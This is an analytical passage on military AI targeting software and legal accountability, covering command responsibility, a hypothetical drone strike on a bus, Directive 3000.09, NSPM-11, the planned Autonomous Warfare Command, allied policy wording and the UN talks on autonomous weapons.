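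None of these wars shows the effect of AI alone, because other things changed at the same time. When the United States used Maven at a new scale in Iran, it had also scrapped its civilian-harm plan and was attacking a much larger set of targets than in its recent campaigns. Israel loosened its rules in the same weeks that it began using machine-generated lists on a large scale. Ukrainian teams adopted machine guidance because jamming had got worse. Comparing civilian deaths before and after the adoption of AI therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes.

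Basic facts about the use of AI are missing too. Jon Bateman said on his Carnegie Endowment podcast that the American government would not explain which AI systems it was using in Iran or how well they worked. The government may not always know. Tech Policy Press reports that the Pentagon could not determine whether AI had played a part in American strikes in Iraq in 2024. Without a record of which recommendations came from software, nobody can tell whether the software was wrong more often than human analysts.

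The wars leave open how targeting software affects the checking of targets, and an exercise could answer part of that question. An armed force could give two targeting teams the same 500 files, a few of them deliberately out of date, and let only one team use the software. It could then count how many of the outdated files each team approved, first at a comfortable pace and then at the pace of the first day in Iran. The exercise would not show how officers behave under missile fire.

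## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

AI makes it harder to establish who should answer for an unlawful strike. More people contribute to each strike, and some, such as programmers and testers, never see the target. Courts can already hold leaders responsible for crimes they neither committed nor ordered, but the courts developed this doctrine for leaders whose subordinates were all human. Military policies and the UN talks on autonomous weapons add other duties, which mostly concern weapons rather than the software that proposes targets.

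### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of a subordinate's war crime. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. A subordinate committed a crime.
2. The superior had effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish it.
3. The superior knew about the crime, or should have known.
4. The superior failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, or to punish it afterwards.

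Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I oblige commanders to prevent and report breaches, and Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute sets a similar test. They differ on what a superior should have known. The Protocol covers superiors who had information pointing to a crime, while the statute can also cover those who had none because they never asked. The United States has joined neither treaty, but its Supreme Court accepted the basic principle of command responsibility in the 1946 case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita.

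Rank alone doesn't prove effective control. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it was for him to investigate from another country.

A general whose drone units had lost their radio links could make a similar argument about the hours when the units were out of contact. The argument would be weaker for the weeks beforehand, when the general could still choose the limits, staffing and training, and for the days afterwards, when the general could investigate. A superior who delegates decisions still has a duty to act, though at different times.

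### One strike and five people

Suppose a general allows a drone unit to attack troop carriers in one district. The software may start a strike if it identifies a troop carrier with at least 90 per cent confidence, unless an operator objects within eight seconds. The unit commander has put one operator on the evening shift, and that operator receives a new recommendation every 15 seconds. A contractor's software team has just updated the recognition model. A military tester found that the new version labels one bus in twelve as a troop carrier at dusk. The tester reported this to the general's headquarters, but nobody there passed it on.

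At dusk the software recommends a strike on a bus. The operator doesn't object, and 19 villagers die.

The strike was probably unlawful, because a second drone was close enough to check the vehicle from the side and nobody used it. But failing to take a feasible precaution is not automatically a war crime. To convict someone of attacking civilians, a court normally has to find that they meant to hit civilians or knew that they would, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. The operator thought the bus was a troop carrier. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so if no person committed one, neither the unit commander nor the general can be guilty through it, however careless they were. The software can't count as the subordinate, because a machine can't commit a crime.

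After an inquiry into its 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the American military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

Now suppose this is the fourth bus hit in a week. The unit commander has watched video of the first three strikes and changed nothing, and they have appeared in the general's daily summary.

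| Person | What they could have changed | After the first bus | After the fourth bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The limits, the staffing and whether to accept the update | Possible discipline for ignoring the test report | Command responsibility, if a subordinate's conduct was criminal |
| Unit commander | The operator's workload and the hours of operation | Possible discipline for giving one person 240 decisions an hour | Possible guilt for continuing recklessly |
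| Operator | Whether to object | Little or no blame, with eight seconds and no second image | More blame, if they knew about the earlier buses |
| Software team | The model and the warnings that came with it | Probably a contractual matter | Serious trouble if they knew about the flaw and hid it |
| Tester | How clearly the report described the flaw | None, because the tester reported it | None, unless they softened later results |

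The software team is the hardest group to hold responsible in court. Its members are civilians outside the chain of command, so the general cannot punish them as subordinates. American law also shields many military contractors from lawsuits over faulty designs if the government approved precise specifications and the contractor warned it of any dangers only the contractor knew about. This gives companies a good reason to report flaws. It also means that once the government has been warned, it is mostly responsible for acting on the warning.

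### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users can no longer predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He wrote that if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human did it, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine.

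The gap is narrower than it looks for the first bus, which seems to fit this description. The unit commander could face discipline without having committed a war crime. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty, although victims often have no court in which to claim it. A commander who uses a weapon without being able to predict its effects has also made a choice that a court or a superior can judge.

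Deadly mistakes for which nobody is guilty also happened before AI, as Kunduz shows, but software can leave each person with a smaller share of the relevant knowledge. In the example, the tester knew the error rate, the unit commander knew the workload, and the operator saw the picture. Anyone who had known all three would have been reckless to let the strikes continue. Because nobody did, each person can plausibly claim to have made an honest mistake.

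Blame for a failure may settle on the human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator can absorb blame and so protect the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Investigators tend to focus on what the records contain. A log will probably show that the operator had a chance to object and did not, while the decision to leave one person on the shift may be in a staffing spreadsheet that nobody thinks to request. Officials who stress that a human makes the final decision can unintentionally direct investigators towards the person who had the least power to prevent the mistake.

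One approach is to assign responsibility in advance, as Devitt's directive for autonomous systems would do. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, doubts that this is enough. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it told UN delegates that responsibility can be meaningful only if the weapons are under meaningful human control.

Naming a responsible person can help, because a general who has to sign a statement that one person can review 240 recommendations an hour will probably ask how that is possible. But putting a name on a form doesn't give that person the information or power to do the job, and the assignment is fair only if they can change what they answer for. In the example, the tester's results should have been sent to the unit commander by name. The unit commander should have set a maximum number of recommendations per operator, and the general should have decided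 what to do when it was exceeded, such as holding fire or sending more staff. If the general chose to continue above the maximum, the order would show who had accepted the risk.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomy is directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the setting. A ship's captain might meet the requirement by choosing when to switch on an automatic defence system, while a strike in a town might require someone to look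 at each target.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and the directive calls it operator-supervised if a person is on the loop.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The officials consider such things as realistic testing, training, and whether operators can understand the controls. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, nor do supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.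 The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

The boundary between these categories can be unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks it saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether an operator can still be said to have selected the targets, and whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

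Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can also depend on the instructions its operators follow. Anduril's Altius drone could reportedly complete a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each engagement. Without that requirement, the same drone could count as autonomous.

Decision-support software largely falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. Maven could rank a thousand targets for people to approve without this senior review, but a drone that chose among four tanks by itself would need it. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI in 2020, but they are general and don't require this review.

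For weapons, the directive covers the attack itself and also requires senior officials to consider design, testing and training. It doesn't limit how many decisions an operator may face in an hour, so the drone unit in the example could have passed its review with one decision every five minutes and later faced one every 15 seconds.

### NSPM-11 and Congress

In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on military AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes it as an instruction to the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that.

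The 90 days ended in early September. As of 6 December 2026 there was no sign of a published update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it.

According to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026), the memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed. The ban protects units from losing a tool during a battle because of a dispute with its supplier. If it also applies when a company discovers a dangerous fault, the company could only warn the military, and someone in the military would need the authority to switch the model off. The updated directive could name that person.

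Congress has mostly left the content of the policy to the Pentagon and asked to be kept informed. Under the defence authorisation act for 2024, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. These notices and reports could show Congress what the department has delegated to weapons, but they don't have to include how many recommendations each officer reviews. A yearly review of the policy is also much less demanding than setting an expiry date for each system's approval, because a model may change several times in a year.

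### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also wants to change who runs its drone forces. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). About three months earlier, he had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

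The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces. Combatant commanders use those forces in operations and answer to the defence secretary and the president. The new command would have "service-like authorities" over unmanned systems, so it would also do some of the services' work. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles. It trains its forces and buys some of their equipment, but regional commanders usually direct their missions.

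Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November the department is to discuss the new authorities with Congress by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command of this kind. If it doesn't, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Congress would then have less say in the command's limits.

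The command's exact authorities are still undecided, including whether it will direct attacks or mainly supply forces to others. Its approved mission emphasises working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned forces, which sounds more like a supply role. In that case, a drone team in the Pacific might take orders from the regional commander while using software and training from Autonomous Warfare Command.

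That arrangement could help, because a single headquarters would receive test results and accident reports from every region. But the arrangement could also split responsibility for a strike like the one on the bus, because the regional commander would control the workload and Autonomous Warfare Command the update. A court applying command responsibility would look for the superior who could have prevented or punished the crime, regardless of the organisation chart. The department could avoid much of the confusion by deciding in advance which headquarters must suspend a faulty model and how quickly the other must comply.

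### British, Australian and NATO wording

Allies use similar phrases that put the emphasis in different places. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares them:

| Policy | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States, directive of 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Britain, policy of November 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" |
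| Britain, wider AI framework | "meaningful human control", through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO, principles of 2021, revised in 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australia, policy of March 2026 | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls |

A commander can exercise judgement days before an attack, whereas oversight suggests that someone is watching while it happens, and control suggests that they can change the outcome. But the American, British and NATO policies all rely on the word "appropriate" or something close to it, so the people applying each policy decide how much human involvement is needed. The difference in scope matters more in practice. Unlike the American policy, the British and NATO policies cover military AI in general, so they apply to targeting software as well as to weapons.

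Australia's policy also covers decision support, but according to an article in The Cove, it doesn't yet define the standard an officer must meet. The article describes an Australian commander on a night shift with allied forces, a post the writer has held. An ally's software recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The commander did not build the model, has never met the analysts who studied the target, and has to ask whether the allied or the Australian standard applies. Australian law applies, because allies can share software without sharing legal responsibility, but the commander has no written procedure for checking the recommendation against that law.

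### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's expert group, covered much more than the final decision to attack. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. These limits are close to the order a commander might write for a drone team. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person. States should also train operators, test weapons in realistic simulations, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Most of this was advice, introduced by "should", but states "must" have effective ways to investigate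 and report incidents that may have broken the law.

The wording on human control had already softened. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft stated only that such control and judgement were "needed", and listed measures that states should take to ensure them.

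By July 2026 a new draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these and the draft's other measures for human control essential. But the draft did not include the ICRC's proposals to ban targeting people with these weapons and to limit their targets to objects that are military by nature.

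The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that it still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final text dropped the words on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and references to design and development and to ethics. These cuts matter most for people like the software team and the tester, who largely finish their work before anyone plans an attack. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, was more positive. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and noted that they still include risk-reduction measures at various stages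 of a weapon's life.

In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do. A drone that could select its own targets would be covered even if an army's procedures required a person to approve each one. This is stricter than the American approach as Just Security describes it, under which changing the procedure may change the category. The definition applies if the people planning an attack specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon picks among them, but not if they identify a particular formation of tanks, because they have then chosen the targets themselves. It also doesn't cover software that recommends targets but has no weapon attached.

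Governments also interpret the agreed words differently. Turkey stated for the record that control and human judgement need not mean constant direct control, and that a weapon may act within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Under either interpretation, an army could satisfy the text largely through orders given in advance.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the conference from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether that instrument will be binding. Switzerland,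 whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Support for such rules is nonetheless wide. In November, campaigners counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, those states cannot start negotiations if the countries with the most advanced weapons object.

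### Workload and records

None of these rules limits how many recommendations one person may review, although several would help an investigator ask about it.

| Rule | Delegation before the attack | Reviewer's workload | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Covered by the duty to prevent crimes | Possible evidence of what a superior should have known | Commanders must report breaches |
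| Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing, training and senior review, for weapons only | No limit | Documents on design and testing |
| NATO principles | Human responsibility, in general terms | No limit | Traceability, in general terms |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Advice to reduce automation bias | Investigation and reporting of incidents |

The Cove's article suggests procedures that units could try without waiting for new doctrine. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the data source, and the commander would acknowledge each before deciding. Strikes above a set level of risk to civilians would need a second person's approval. Each strike based on an AI recommendation would leave a record of the model, its confidence and the checks people made. The article also raises the possibility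 of a new legal review whenever someone updates or replaces the model behind decision-support software.

These ideas are useful, and most would take little to adopt. But the article also proposes that the legal officer work through five questions before each strike, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. With 30 seconds to advise, the officer would have six seconds per question. The procedure would work only if someone senior had already ensured that most decisions allowed more time.

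The proposed strike record would not show how busy the reviewer was. Investigators could learn that a commander checked the model's name and confidence score, but not whether the commander made one decision in those 90 seconds or six. A unit could fix this by also recording when each recommendation arrived, how long the reviewer looked at it, and how many others were waiting.
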